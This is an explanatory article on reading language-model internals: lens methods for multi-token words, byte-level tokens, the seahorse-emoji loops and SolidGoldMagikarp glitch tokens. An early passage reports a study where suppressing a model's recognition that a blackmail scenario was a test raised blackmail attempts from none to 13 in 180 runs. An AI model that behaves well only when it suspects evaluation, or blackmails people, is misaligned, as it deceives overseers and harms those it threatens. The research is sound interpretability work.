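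"Black" and "ext" are ambiguous by themselves. "Black" is a colour, and "ext" could begin "extortion", "external" or "extra". With "leverage" and "scandal" nearby, "blackmail" and "extortion" are very likely the right completions. But a reader who fills them in also relies on the transcript and on knowing what the test is for, so the completed word is weaker evidence of what the activation represents than an entry reading "blackmail" would have been.

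The second failure occurs on a question that the model can answer only through the concept of photosynthesis, which the prompt does not name. The closest token in the J-lens readout is "phot", which also begins "photon" and "photograph".

In the third case, Gurnee and colleagues tried to change the model's answer. They write the activation as some amount of one lens vector, some amount of another and a remainder, then swap the two amounts and leave the remainder unchanged. This often works for concepts that have their own tokens. Swapping "spider" and "ant" changes the number of legs from 8 to 6, and across 50 questions with one unspoken step, such swaps made the matching answer Sonnet 4.5's first choice 70% of the time. They then asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*, and the model answered "Russian". Swapping the vectors for "tch" and "beeth", the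 first tokens of Tchaikovsky's and Beethoven's names, did not change the answer to "German".

The failed exchange suggests that the later layers compute the nationality from some other direction, and that the "tch" vector has more to do with starting to write the name. If "tch" were just a bad label for the direction that represents Tchaikovsky, the exchange should have worked as it did for the spider. A fragment on a list can therefore indicate which word is involved without its vector being the direction to intervene on.

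The same study nevertheless used some fragments in an experiment. Gurnee and colleagues collected 28 tokens from the J-lens lists on the blackmail test that, in their judgment, unambiguously showed the model recognizing the situation as artificial. Eight of the 28 are not words: "fak", "fict", "hypoth", "fals", "artific", "simul", "evalu" and "experi". "Bench" and "synth" are words, but here they are presumably also the beginnings of longer words. When the researchers removed the directions for all 28 tokens from the model's middle layers, the share of runs in which it said that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. Attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 runs to 13.

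The effect on behaviour shows that the set as a whole matters, but not that each member does. "Unambiguously" is also too strong for a few of them, since "simul" also begins "simultaneous" and "experi" also begins "experience". However, "experi" is unlikely to stand for "experience" if that word has its own token in Claude's vocabulary.

### Success by word length

Gurnee and colleagues measured the problem with 126 questions, each involving an unspoken intermediate concept whose name took one to four tokens. They counted the J-lens as successful if the concept was among its top ten entries. It did well on one-token concepts and got sharply worse as the names grew longer. They also tried swapping concepts in 112 pairs, 53 with one-token names and 59 with longer ones, and counted how often the answer changed to match the swap. The success rate was again significantly lower for the longer names.

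If the 126 questions are spread evenly over the four lengths, each length has only about 31. A success rate of 50% on 31 questions has a 95% confidence interval of about 33% to 67%. That is enough to detect a sharp fall, but not to determine whether three-token names do worse than two-token ones.

Averaging the J-lens scores over all of a word's pieces did not help, probably because the later pieces score very low. An activation about blackmail can do little to raise the score of "mail" except where "black" has just been written, and the 128,000 tokens of ordinary text used to compute *J* will contain few such places. If "black" scores 5.0 and "mail" scores 0.5, the average is 2.75, so any one-token word with a score of 3 ranks above "blackmail", though it would rank below "black" alone.

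Long names also tend to be rare, because byte-pair encoding gives single tokens to frequent strings. A model might represent rare concepts more weakly, which would make any lens do worse on long names. But the repair found long names about as often as short ones, which counts against this explanation.

### Templates for whole words

The repair, called the template lens, drops the unembedding matrix and builds a vector for each word from examples. Gurnee and colleagues drew up a list of about 12,700 common words. For each word *w*, they had Claude write short passages that lead up to *w* and stop just before it, with varied topics and styles, and without using the word. They ran the model over the passages, recorded the activation at the last position and averaged these activations into a mean vector μ(*w*) for every layer. The template is

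*t*(*w*) = (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹ (μ(*w*) − μ)

where μ is the mean activation over the passages for all words and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary in each direction and which variations go together. *I* is the identity matrix and λ a small constant.

Subtracting μ removes whatever all the passages have in common, such as stopping in mid-sentence. Multiplying by the inverse covariance, a step called whitening, reduces the weight of directions in which activations vary a lot. Suppose activations had two independent coordinates, with variances of 100 and 1, and the mean for "blackmail" was 5 above the overall mean on the first and 2 above it on the second. The raw difference points mainly along the first coordinate, even though the mean is only half a standard deviation above average there and two standard deviations above average on the second. Dividing each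 difference by its variance gives 0.05 and 2, so the template points almost entirely along the second coordinate. The constant λ keeps a coordinate that barely varies from dominating the result.

There is a mathematical reason to expect such a vector to resemble a J-lens vector. For a normally distributed activation *x* and a smooth function *g*, Stein's lemma states that

average of ∇*g*(*x*) = Σ⁻¹ × average of *g*(*x*)(*x* − μ)

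where ∇*g* is the gradient of *g*. Let *g*(*x*) be the probability that *w* comes next. The left side is then the average effect of a small change in the activation on the model's chance of saying *w*, which is roughly what the J-lens computes for a one-token word. On the right, the average of *g*(*x*)(*x* − μ) equals the overall probability of *w* times (μ(*w*) − μ), provided μ(*w*) is the mean over all contexts in which *w* comes next. Apart from a scale factor and λ, that is the template. The conditions hold only loosely, as Gurnee and colleagues point out. Real activations are not normally distributed, and the next word depends on more than the activation at one position.

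The template lens succeeded in all three cases where the J-lens failed. It listed "blackmail" as a whole word where the J-lens had listed "black" and "ext", and it ranked "photosynthesis" near the top. Exchanging the Tchaikovsky and Beethoven templates changed "Russian" to "German", and the reverse exchange worked on a question about Beethoven. In the tests by word length, the template lens's success rate stayed roughly constant for words of one to four tokens, both for lists and for exchanges.

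The two methods are about equal for one-token concepts. In these tests, the template lens did slightly worse on lists and somewhat better on exchanges, but the pattern was reversed on the earlier set of 50 questions.

A template might respond to a word's usual surroundings instead of the word. Passages leading up to "blackmail" will often be about secrets and threats, and so are the emails. The exchange of composers is better evidence because it changed an answer, but it has a similar weakness. Passages leading up to "Tchaikovsky" will often mention Russia, so the template may also partly encode "Russian". Gurnee and colleagues tested J-lens vectors for this kind of leak by comparing layers. Exchanging the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier than exchanging the answer, which should not happen if the first exchange works only by introducing the answer. They describe no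 such check for templates, where the risk is greater.

### What the repair gets wrong

The template lens sometimes lists the final answer in early layers where the J-lens would show the intermediate step. The tuned lens has the same fault. Both are fitted to predict the model's output, and early activations often contain enough clues to guess it. This is a serious fault for anyone who wants to see the steps, because a list containing the right answer looks like a success.

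The lens can be checked against a known answer in the last layer, where the model is about to write its next word. In transcripts where that word was on the list of 12,700, the template lens had it in the top ten only 67% of the time. The J-lens predicted the next token more reliably. The template lens missed a third of the words even where it is easiest to check, which is a reason not to read much into a word's absence elsewhere.

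A small set of words also ranked near the top on a large share of transcripts unrelated to them. Gurnee and colleagues deleted these words from the list, a fix they call effective but unprincipled. As a result, the words can no longer appear in the lens's readouts even when they do apply.

Finally, someone has to choose the vocabulary beforehand. This was also true of the tokenizer's vocabulary, but adding templates takes a lot of computation. Each template takes a few hundred runs of the model, so 12,700 of them take several million, whereas one set of backward passes per layer gives J-lens vectors for every token at once. Templates can't cover phrases, because there are too many to list.

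The oracle lens, tested on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, avoids the fixed list by using a second model to propose short phrases whose template-like vectors sum to approximately the activation. This requires training two extra models. On the blackmail transcript, it produced "expose his affair and".

### When a fragment is the right answer

Sometimes the piece of a word on a list is exactly what the model is about to write. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Claude's tokenizer splits "crookedly" into "cr", "ook" and "edly". The J-lens lists at "ook" change with depth:

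| Part of the model | Top entries at "ook" | What they correspond to |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layers | "fruit", "thoughts", "imagine", "thinking" | the instruction to think about something |
| Later layers | "orange", sometimes "lemon" | the fruits |
| Last few layers | "edly" | the next token of the copied sentence |

The entry "edly" is the only one in the table that anyone can verify, by looking at what the model writes next. Without the sentence as context, it looks like a meaningless fragment produced by the tokenizer.

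This is a general change near the end of the model. Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100 by depth, and they find that the J-lens gives coherent concepts from about layer 38 to layer 92. In the last few layers, its agreement with the model's next token rises steeply. Little computation remains for *J* to approximate, so *J* is close to the identity matrix and the readout is close to an ordinary prediction. Gurnee and colleagues call these last layers "motor" layers, by analogy with the brain areas that control movement.

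A third reason for fragments is that the logit lens reads early-layer activations in the wrong coordinates. On a question whose intermediate steps are "color" and "Mars", the logit lens gave "vah", "valea" and "general" at layers below 58, while the J-lens already showed the steps there. None of these tokens is the start of a relevant word or the next token.

For an activation, a researcher can usually tell which case it is from the layer and the following text. A bare direction has no following text, but a researcher can supply some by running the model over a large corpus and collecting the places where the direction is most active. Gurnee and colleagues do this with dictionary features. They class a feature as motor if, at its strongest activations, the actual next token is among the feature's ten highest-scoring tokens more than 10% of the time.

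The same check is useful for neurons that spell out words. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work, which found neurons in late layers that convert internal representations back into tokens. Such a neuron might activate after " st" and promote "rag" to help the model write "straggler". A reader who saw "rag" in its token list would think of cloth. The list correctly shows which token the neuron promotes, but the reader would be wrong to treat that token as a concept.

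### Words rebuilt from pieces

The template lens relies on the model having a whole-word representation. Most of the evidence for such representations comes from words a model has just read.

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, first tested whether a model's activations distinguish words from non-words. They took 10,000 English words that Llama 2's tokenizer splits into two to four tokens, and made an equal number of non-words by shuffling the pieces, keeping typical endings such as "ing" at the end. They recorded Llama 2 7B's activation at the last token of each item. A simple classifier labelled each test item by the four most similar items in its training data. It did little better than chance in the first layers, but was right 89% of the time at layer 13 of 32.

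That score could reflect how often the tokens occur together rather than recognition of whole words. Kaplan and colleagues therefore repeated the test at the second-to-last token of longer words, where the tokens so far occur together just as often but the word is incomplete. Accuracy fell to 61%, which suggests that most of the signal appears when the word is complete.

They next artificially split words that do have their own tokens, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". In Llama 2 7B, the activation at the last piece came to resemble the embedding of the intact word. At layer 15, the nearest vocabulary entry was the intact word for more than 80% of the words, and 93.2% matched in at least one layer. With misspelled words instead of artificially split ones, the match rate peaked at about 40%.

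For this comparison, Kaplan and colleagues used the input embeddings rather than the output vectors because they wanted to know which word the model had just read. In a model with untied embeddings, such as Llama 2, an activation can closely match a whole word's input embedding even when that word ranks low in an ordinary token readout, which uses the output vectors.

Words that really lack a token have no embedding to compare with, so the researchers had the model name them. They gave it the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)" and replaced X with the activation from the word's last token. If the model wrote out all the word's pieces, that single vector must have been enough to identify it. Llama 2 7B succeeded for 64% of the words with activations from layers 5 to 7, and for 77.4% with an activation from at least one layer. For the other 22.6%, either the model has no whole-word representation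 or this prompt fails to bring it out.

A vector that lets the model repeat a word could still be a list of the word's pieces. Evidence on this comes from Feucht and colleagues, who trained linear probes (simple classifiers that multiply an activation by a matrix) to identify the current token and its neighbours from the activation at one position. For most tokens, the probes still worked many layers into the model. But at the last token of a multi-token word, their ability to identify both the current token and the ones before it dropped quickly in the early layers. The researchers tested Llama 2 7B on 80,606 such tokens from Wikipedia articles. Results were similar for Llama 3 8B and for names such as "Star Wars".

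Feucht and colleagues call this erasure and interpret it as a sign that the model replaces the pieces with a unit of meaning. Their example is "northeastern", which Llama 2 splits into " n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which has to do with north or east. "Erasure" overstates what a linear probe can show, because information may survive in a form the probe cannot read. Some evidently does, since Kaplan and colleagues got the model to spell out words from activations at similar depths. The two results are compatible if the activation identifies the word as a unit and later layers can look up its spelling.

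The case is weaker when erasure alone has to identify the words. Feucht and colleagues scored each sequence of *n* tokens by averaging 2*n* + 1 changes in probe probability between layers 1 and 9. One change is for the last token, and the others are for the two tokens before each position. A drop in a token's probability raises the score if that token is inside the sequence and lowers it if the token is outside. "Cal", "g", "ary" should therefore score higher than "g", "ary", because the probability of "Cal" drops at "g".

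The method recovered about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2 from 500 Wikipedia articles, and 44.9% of them were multi-token words or names. It found under 2% of the multi-token words in those articles. For Llama 3, only 5% of the recovered sequences were words or names. Feucht and colleagues suggest that fewer words are split because Llama 3's vocabulary is four times as large, so longer expressions such as "gold medalists" show the effect instead. That is plausible, but they also note that nobody has a true list of a model's units to check the method against.

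Kaplan and colleagues also looked for the mechanism. They found that the last token of a multi-token word attends to the preceding tokens more than a one-token word does in the first two layers, and less in later layers. Feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, then come into play. For 85% of the words examined, one of these layers added a vector that promotes the whole word before the word could be recovered from the residual stream. They conclude that the model gathers the pieces and then retrieves the word from its weights.

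The process seems to have intermediate stages. Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, applied the repetition test to parts of words in Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from 2025. The tokenizer splits "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". The test recovered "Lay" at the second token after one layer, and "Layla" at the last token after five. They report that the beginnings of words merge step by step in the same way in languages from English to Gujarati. Some fragments may therefore be units that the model builds on the way to a word, whether or not the tokenizer has an entry for them.

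### Adding the missing rows

These studies also suggest a different repair for token lists. Kaplan and colleagues gave Llama 2's multi-token words entries of their own, made from the activations in which the words were recoverable, and the model could read and write them without any retraining. As Mehta and colleagues describe the method, the new output vector is

*u*(*w*) = *T h*(*w*)

where *h*(*w*) is the activation at the word's last token, taken from the earliest layer at which the repetition test succeeds. *T* is a rotation fitted on words that already have tokens, so that their activations land as near as possible to their existing output vectors. A token readout could score *u*(*w*) against a direction like any other row. The studies built these rows to shorten texts, however, and good predictions from an enlarged vocabulary do not guarantee good token lists.

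Mehta and colleagues compared this method with simpler ways of making the new vectors, including averaging the vectors for a word's pieces. After they trained only the embeddings further, vectors made from activations did better on topic classification and reading comprehension, by about 20 points for several languages in non-Latin scripts. This agrees with Gurnee and colleagues' finding for the J-lens that averaging the vectors for a word's pieces does not give the vector for the word.

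All this evidence concerns words in the input, but "blackmail" on the template list names something the model had not been shown to have read or written by that point. For unspoken words, the main support is the exchange of templates, which is subject to doubts about leaked answers. A model could rebuild the words it reads and still handle an unspoken idea in some other form.

The need for whole-word entries also varies by language. Mehta and colleagues counted the tokens that Qwen3's tokenizer needs for the same sentences in 111 languages. Hindi took more than four times as many as English. Odia, a language of eastern India, took about ten times as many, although its sentences have about as many characters as the English ones. So most Odia words, like "blackmail", have no token of their own, and many of the tokens that would appear on a list are each only part of a character.

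## Characters split into bytes: the seahorse emoji and garbled strings

Tokenizers can split Odia letters because computers store each letter as three bytes, and many tokenizers build their vocabularies from bytes. A byte is a number from 0 to 255, which programmers usually write as two hexadecimal digits, 00 to FF.

The Unicode standard gives every character a number called a code point, from U+0000 to U+10FFFF in hexadecimal. UTF-8, the encoding used by nearly all text on the web, turns each code point into one to four bytes. The opening bits of each byte mark its role, and the remaining bits, shown as x, carry the code point.

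| Length | Bit pattern | Example | Its bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 byte | 0xxxxxxx | a | 61 |
| 2 bytes | 110xxxxx 10xxxxxx | т (Russian) | D1 82 |
| 3 bytes | 1110xxxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx | 디 (Korean) | EB 94 94 |
| 4 bytes | 11110xxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx | tropical fish emoji | F0 9F 90 A0 |

Thirteen of the 256 possible bytes never occur in valid UTF-8 text. Unicode stops at U+10FFFF, whose encoding begins with F4, so the eleven bytes from F5 to FF are never used. C0 and C1 could only begin two-byte versions of characters that already fit in one byte, which UTF-8 forbids. Land and Bartolo found that some models have tokens for the other 243 bytes but not for these thirteen. Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral have a token for every byte, including the thirteen whose tokens can't be trained on valid text.

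Byte-level BPE, which GPT-2 and Llama 3 use, merges bytes without regard to where a character ends. The two Korean characters 디시 take six bytes, so joining them into one token takes five merges. One possible order builds EB 94, then 디, then EC 8B, then 시, and finally 디시. EB 94 and EC 8B stay in the vocabulary afterwards, as "safeguar" did, but each is the first two bytes of a three-byte character rather than a piece of spelling.

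No software can display EB 94 as text, because EB must be followed by two more bytes and only one is present. Most programs print a replacement symbol instead, often a question mark in a black diamond, so incomplete tokens all look the same. To find tokens that a tokenizer never produces, Land and Bartolo turn each token into text, tokenize the text and check whether the same token comes back. A partial character can't be turned into text, so Land and Bartolo left such tokens out of that test and out of their search for under-trained tokens.

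### Decoding "ëĶĶìĭľ"

The alternative is to print each byte as its own visible character. GPT-2's tokenizer does this, and Llama 3's tokenizer files on Hugging Face follow the same scheme. Of the 256 bytes, 188 have the same number as a printable Unicode character and print as that character, so EB (235) prints as "ë". The other 68, including the space and the control codes, take characters in order from U+0100. The space is the 33rd of these and gets U+0120, the "Ġ" that marks a leading space in GPT-2's token lists. For bytes 7F to A0, the character's number is the byte's number plus 162.

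Neuronpedia, a website that publishes pages about individual dictionary features, has one for a feature from layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B. The token whose score this feature lowers most appears there as "ëĶĶìĭľ". Running the rule backwards gives the bytes:

| Printed | Character's number | Byte | In hexadecimal | In bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ë | 235 | 235 | EB | 11101011 |
| Ķ | 310 | 310 − 162 = 148 | 94 | 10010100 |
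| Ķ | 310 | 310 − 162 = 148 | 94 | 10010100 |
| ì | 236 | 236 | EC | 11101100 |
| ĭ | 301 | 301 − 162 = 139 | 8B | 10001011 |
| ľ | 318 | 318 − 162 = 156 | 9C | 10011100 |

Removing the marker bits from the first three bytes leaves 1011 010100 010100, which is B514 in hexadecimal, the code point of 디. Doing the same to the last three leaves 1100 001011 011100, or C2DC, the code point of 시. The token is therefore 디시, pronounced roughly "dee-shee", one way of writing the letters "DC" in Korean. A wrong mapping would be very unlikely to produce two complete Korean characters. Anyone with the Llama 3.1 tokenizer can confirm the result by decoding the token.

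So this entry is legible text shown in the wrong alphabet, not noise or a partial character. The display hides a possible connection with " Korea", which is on the same list. Another entry, "ÑĤom", is the Russian "том" with only its first letter garbled.

GPT-4o mini's automatic label for the feature is about non-standard encoding and formatting problems. The labelling method uses texts on which a feature is active, not the list of promoted and suppressed tokens. If GPT-4o mini received those texts in the display alphabet, it may have described the display instead of the feature. Neuronpedia shows no activating texts for this feature, so readers can't check this there.

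### An emoji that doesn't exist

Unicode has no seahorse emoji. In September 2025, a user of X posted an exchange in which ChatGPT, then running GPT-5, got this wrong, and SeahorseBench set up the *Seahorse Benchmark* (2025) to test other models on the question. In a typical failure, the model generated a claim that the emoji existed, then a fish or horse emoji, then a correction and another attempt, sometimes repeatedly.

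Theia Vogel, then an independent AI researcher, used the logit lens to explain these loops in a blog post, *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* The analysis is informal, and most later accounts of the mechanism build on it.

Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* (2025) quotes a short version of the explanation, which it credits to Brian Huang. To write "hello", a model has to build a final vector close to the output vector for "hello". To write an emoji, it builds something like the sum of a concept and a general "emoji" component. This works for "horse" because the output vector for the horse emoji is close to that sum. No output vector is a close match for "seahorse" plus "emoji", but the unembedding matrix still scores every token, and the highest-scoring one might be a fish emoji.

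This can be decided by a narrow margin, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each vector has three coordinates, for sea life, horses and emoji, and the model's final vector is (1.0, 0.9, 1.5).

| Token | Output vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fish emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 2.5 |
| Horse emoji | (0, 1, 1) | 2.4 |
| Seahorse emoji, if it existed | (1, 1, 1) | 3.4 |

A seahorse token, if it existed, would have scored highest by a wide margin. Without it, the fish scores highest by only 0.1, and raising the horse coordinate from 0.9 to 1.1 would put the horse first. That may be why accounts of the failure differ over which animal appears.

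A Hacker News commenter summarized the post similarly, saying that the middle layers contain both the concept and an "emoji indicator". On a logit-lens list, the concept can appear as a word such as "horse", while the emoji part may appear as bytes because many emoji have no single token.

| Emoji | Bytes | In the display alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Tropical fish | F0 9F 90 A0 | ðŁĲł |
| Horse face | F0 9F 90 B4 | ðŁĲ´ |
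| Unicorn | F0 9F A6 84 | ðŁ¦Ħ |

An entry "ðŁ" on such a list therefore indicates that the model is about to write an emoji, but gives almost no information about which one. If "ðŁĲ" is a token, it narrows the choice to 64 characters, all of them animals or parts of animals, and the fish and the horse still differ only in the last byte. This complicates the account in which the model picks the nearest emoji in one step. Where an emoji takes several tokens, the opening "ðŁ" would be right for a seahorse too, and the error comes one or two tokens later. The wording "token(s)" in the explanation that Science Surf quotes allows for this, but the idea of a single closest token fits only tokenizers that store the whole fish as one entry.

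### Two errors and a rival account

Before it prints any emoji, the model mistakenly writes that a seahorse emoji exists. The missing output vector can't explain that mistake. In a passage quoted in duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji*, Vogel suggested that many people in the training data believe the emoji exists, or that people and models both infer this from the many other sea animals in Unicode. A formal proposal for a seahorse emoji was rejected in 2018.

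Spicker (2026), in *The Model Has No Seahorse*, argues that the failed attempt to write the emoji is not an ordinary hallucination, because the model represents what it is trying to write and lacks only the means to write it. A reader on Hacker News had already made the same argument, and another had replied that the hallucination is the earlier claim that the emoji exists. Both can be right, because they describe different sentences in the model's answer. A list that shows "horse" beside emoji bytes would support Spicker's description of the failed attempt, but it would look much the same whether or not the model had any record that the emoji was missing.

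The model then loops because it reads the wrong animal back as input, which makes a correction a likely continuation. Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji* reports a similar explanation from a commentator named van der Meulen, who says that statements followed by corrections are common in training text. He explains the wrong animal differently, saying that the model splits "seahorse" into "sea" and "horse", and that "sea" leads it to emoji of marine life.

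That explanation places the fault in the input, whereas the lens account places it in the output. Kaplan and colleagues and Feucht and colleagues found that models often recover a whole word from its pieces within a few layers, which is evidence against the input account. If the input account is right, a model whose tokenizer keeps "seahorse" whole should have less trouble. The lens account attributes the failure to the missing output vector, so it predicts the same failure with any emoji that a model treats as real but Unicode lacks, however the tokenizer divides its name.

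A logit-lens list provides only correlational evidence, so it can't distinguish between them. An intervention would test them more directly. A researcher could remove the "horse" part of the activation and see whether the fish becomes more frequent, or replace the seahorse part with "dolphin", which does have an emoji, and see whether the model prints that emoji and stops.

Asking newer chatbots the original question is no longer a clean test, because a correct answer could come from text about the failure rather than from a change in how the model turns concepts into emoji. In heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji*, Gemini and Meta AI correctly answered that there was no such emoji, and both had information about the blog post on the phenomenon. Results also varied within ChatGPT. One Hacker News reader reported that it explained the error sensibly, then added as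 a fun fact that Unicode does have a seahorse emoji and went into the usual loop. Another got a correct answer after the model had reasoned for nearly two minutes.

### Scripts that share their first bytes

Emoji share their opening bytes with other groups of characters. A reader can learn less from a partial character when more code points begin with the same bytes.

| Token's bytes | Printed as | Code points that begin this way | What they include |
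|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Ñ | 64 | Cyrillic letters |
| EB | ë | 4,096 | Korean syllables |
| E0 | à | 2,048 | Hindi, Tamil, Odia, Thai, Tibetan and other scripts |
| E0 AC | à¬ | 64 | Odia |
| F0 9F | ðŁ | 4,096 | most emoji |

The byte EB identifies the script but not the syllable. With E0, even the script is uncertain, so a Hindi word and an Odia word can produce the same top entry, and only the next byte separates them. A later byte alone reveals even less about the character, because bytes 80 to BF continue characters in every script that needs more than one byte. In the display alphabet used on these lists, "à" and "ë" each represent a single raw byte, not the French letters they resemble. The letter "ë" takes two bytes and prints as "Ã«".

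A shared first byte also affects the ranking because it adds together the probabilities of unrelated words, whereas surface variants split the probability of one word. Suppose a model gives 0.3 to an English word and 0.2 to each of three Korean words that begin with the byte EB. If none of the Korean characters has its own token, EB ranks first with 0.6, although the English word is the most likely single word. Wendler and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by using only Chinese words that are whole tokens, but the same restriction in Odia would leave few words to study.

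With an activation, a researcher can often complete the character by appending the partial token to the text, running the model again and reading the list at the new position. This takes at most three extra steps for a four-byte character. For a bare direction that promotes the byte EB, the best available check is to look at the Korean tokens that hold whole characters. If many unrelated ones also score high, the direction probably promotes Korean text in general. If only a few do, it more likely promotes a particular syllable or word.

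## SolidGoldMagikarp: strange tokens at the centre of GPT-J's embeddings

Some vocabulary entries are complete, legible strings that hardly ever appeared in a model's training data, unlike partial characters, which usually come from text that appeared there many times. Two researchers came across these rare strings in early 2023, when the same few kept turning up as the nearest token to unrelated vectors.

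*SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) describes a method that searches for a prompt that makes a model produce a chosen output. Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were building it at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI alignment researchers. The search adjusts embeddings in small steps and is designed to keep them close to those of real tokens. The method works only if neighbouring embeddings have related meanings. To check this, Rumbelow and Watkins ran k-means, an algorithm that groups points into clusters around each cluster's average, on the token embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J.

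Many clusters made sense, but when Rumbelow and Watkins looked up the token nearest to each cluster's centre, they got strings such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". The same few strings appeared in many runs, and the token nearest to a centre was rarely a member of that cluster.

They first guessed that these tokens had the shortest vectors, which turned out to be wrong. Their second guess was that the tokens lay closest to the centroid, the average of all 50,257 embeddings. That was right for GPT-J and for the smallest GPT-2. These are some of the distances in GPT-J:

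| Token | Distance from the centroid |
|---|---|
| " attRot" (the closest) | 0.0618 |
| "EStreamFrame" | 0.0626 |
| " SolidGoldMagikarp" | 0.0628 |
| " RandomRedditor" (28th) | 0.0642 |
| " davidjl" (29th) | 0.0682 |
| "reportprint" (50th) | 0.1450 |
| Average over all tokens | 1.0029 |
| The farthest token | 1.3086 |

Thirteen of the first 28 entries print only as a replacement symbol. Their vocabulary numbers identify them as the thirteen bytes that never occur in valid UTF-8 text. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is the same distance from the centroid as these bytes, which is better evidence of missing training than its odd name.

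### Asking for the string back

Rumbelow and Watkins found little about the strings on the web, so they asked ChatGPT about them. When they told it to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it wrote "distribute". For " TheNitromeFan" it wrote "182", and for most of the others it stopped after the opening quotation mark. Davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3, gave stranger replies. It said it couldn't hear the user, substituted other words, spelled out nonsense letter by letter, and in a few cases wrote insults. Some replies changed from one run to the next at temperature 0, a setting at which a model should always pick its most likely token. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that several tokens were almost equally likely, so rounding errors changed which one the model picked.

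They then tested all 50,257 tokens with the same kind of request and narrowed the failures to 374, classing 133 as "truly weird" and 241 as "merely confused". Most of the confused ones are fragments. ChatGPT returned "ignty" as "sovereignty" and "ysics" as "physics", which suggests that it had learned these pieces as parts of words and tended not to write them alone. "ignty" and " attRot" look equally odd on a token list, but only "ignty" is recognisable as part of a word.

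This evidence has a gap because the replies came from ChatGPT and GPT-3, whose embeddings OpenAI had not released, while the distances came from GPT-2 and GPT-J. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) narrowed the gap by testing the open models directly. Each prompt showed three strings being repeated, then gave a fourth for the model to copy.

| Model | 85 strange tokens | 100 English words | 100 nonsense strings |
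|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 21% | 82% | 89% |
| GPT-2 XL | 51% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-J | 20% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-J copied every random string of letters and digits, so unfamiliar text was not the problem. A random string splits into several tokens that appeared often in training, whereas " attRot" is a single token whose vector may never have been trained.

Untied embeddings can't fully explain why GPT-J did badly, because GPT-2 Small has tied embeddings and did about as badly. A reader had suggested this explanation because, when embeddings are untied, repeating a token requires an output vector the model was never trained to use.

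OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT by 14 February 2023, but the problem kept returning. Willison (2023) reported that in June, GPT-4 still read " davidjl" as "jndl" or "JDL". Willison (2025) links to a similar exploration of the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and R1, which mistook the token " Nameeee" for an emoji or a mathematical expression.

### Why an untrained vector is close to everything

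In a model with untied embeddings, a token's input vector gets a training signal only when the token appears in the input. Land and Bartolo explain that otherwise only weight decay, a small pull towards zero that many training set-ups include, can change the vector. The vector of a token that never appears therefore stays at its starting value, which is usually small, or shrinks towards zero. Trained vectors point in many different directions, so their average is also short, and the untrained vector ends up near it.

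If a vector has shrunk to zero, its distance from the centroid equals the centroid's length. This would explain why the first 28 tokens in GPT-J are all at nearly the same distance. It also means the rejected guess about short vectors was a good one for GPT-J, where Land and Bartolo later used the length of the input vector to find candidate under-trained tokens.

An invented example in four dimensions shows the effect on a list of nearest neighbours. The vectors *p* = (0.4, 0, 0.6, 0) and *q* = (0, 0.4, 0, 0.6) are perpendicular. The vocabulary has two trained tokens and one token whose vector has shrunk to zero.

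| Token | Vector | Distance to *p* | Distance to *q* | Dot product with *p* | Dot product with *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| " river" | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.85 | 1.23 | 0.4 | 0 |
| " violin" | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1.23 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Under-trained | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |

The under-trained token is the nearest entry to both vectors by Euclidean (straight-line) distance, although *p* points partly towards " river" and *q* partly towards " violin".

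This is normal with thousands of coordinates, because two unrelated vectors are then almost perpendicular. If both have length 1, they are √2 (about 1.41) apart, while each is only 1 away from a token at zero. A trained token is closer to the vector than the untrained one only if its cosine similarity with the vector is above 0.5, which takes a fairly close match. The argument also applies to a token at a nonzero centroid, because adding the same vector to every point leaves all the distances unchanged.

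Cluster centres are especially prone to this because averaging makes them short. Suppose every member of a cluster has length 1 and the centre has length 0.6. The average squared distance from the members to the centre is then 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, so a typical member is 0.8 from the centre, while the token at zero is 0.6 from it. K-means puts each token in only one cluster, but the same token can be the nearest entry to a hundred different centres. This explains the pattern that puzzled Rumbelow and Watkins.

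A reader pointed out under the second post that statisticians call this effect hubness. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) illustrates the cause with random points. In 300 dimensions, most pairs were about 25 apart and none were closer than 20. When distances are this similar, a point slightly nearer the mean than the rest becomes the nearest neighbour of many others, even though it doesn't resemble any of them.

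Ranking by cosine doesn't necessarily help. Rumbelow and Watkins listed the closest tokens by cosine and found the strange ones near almost any token they tried. This can happen when all the embeddings share a component. Suppose each trained vector is the centroid plus an individual part that is as long as the centroid and perpendicular to it and to every other individual part. Two trained vectors then have a cosine of 0.5, but a trained vector and a token at the centroid have a cosine of 1/√2, about 0.71.

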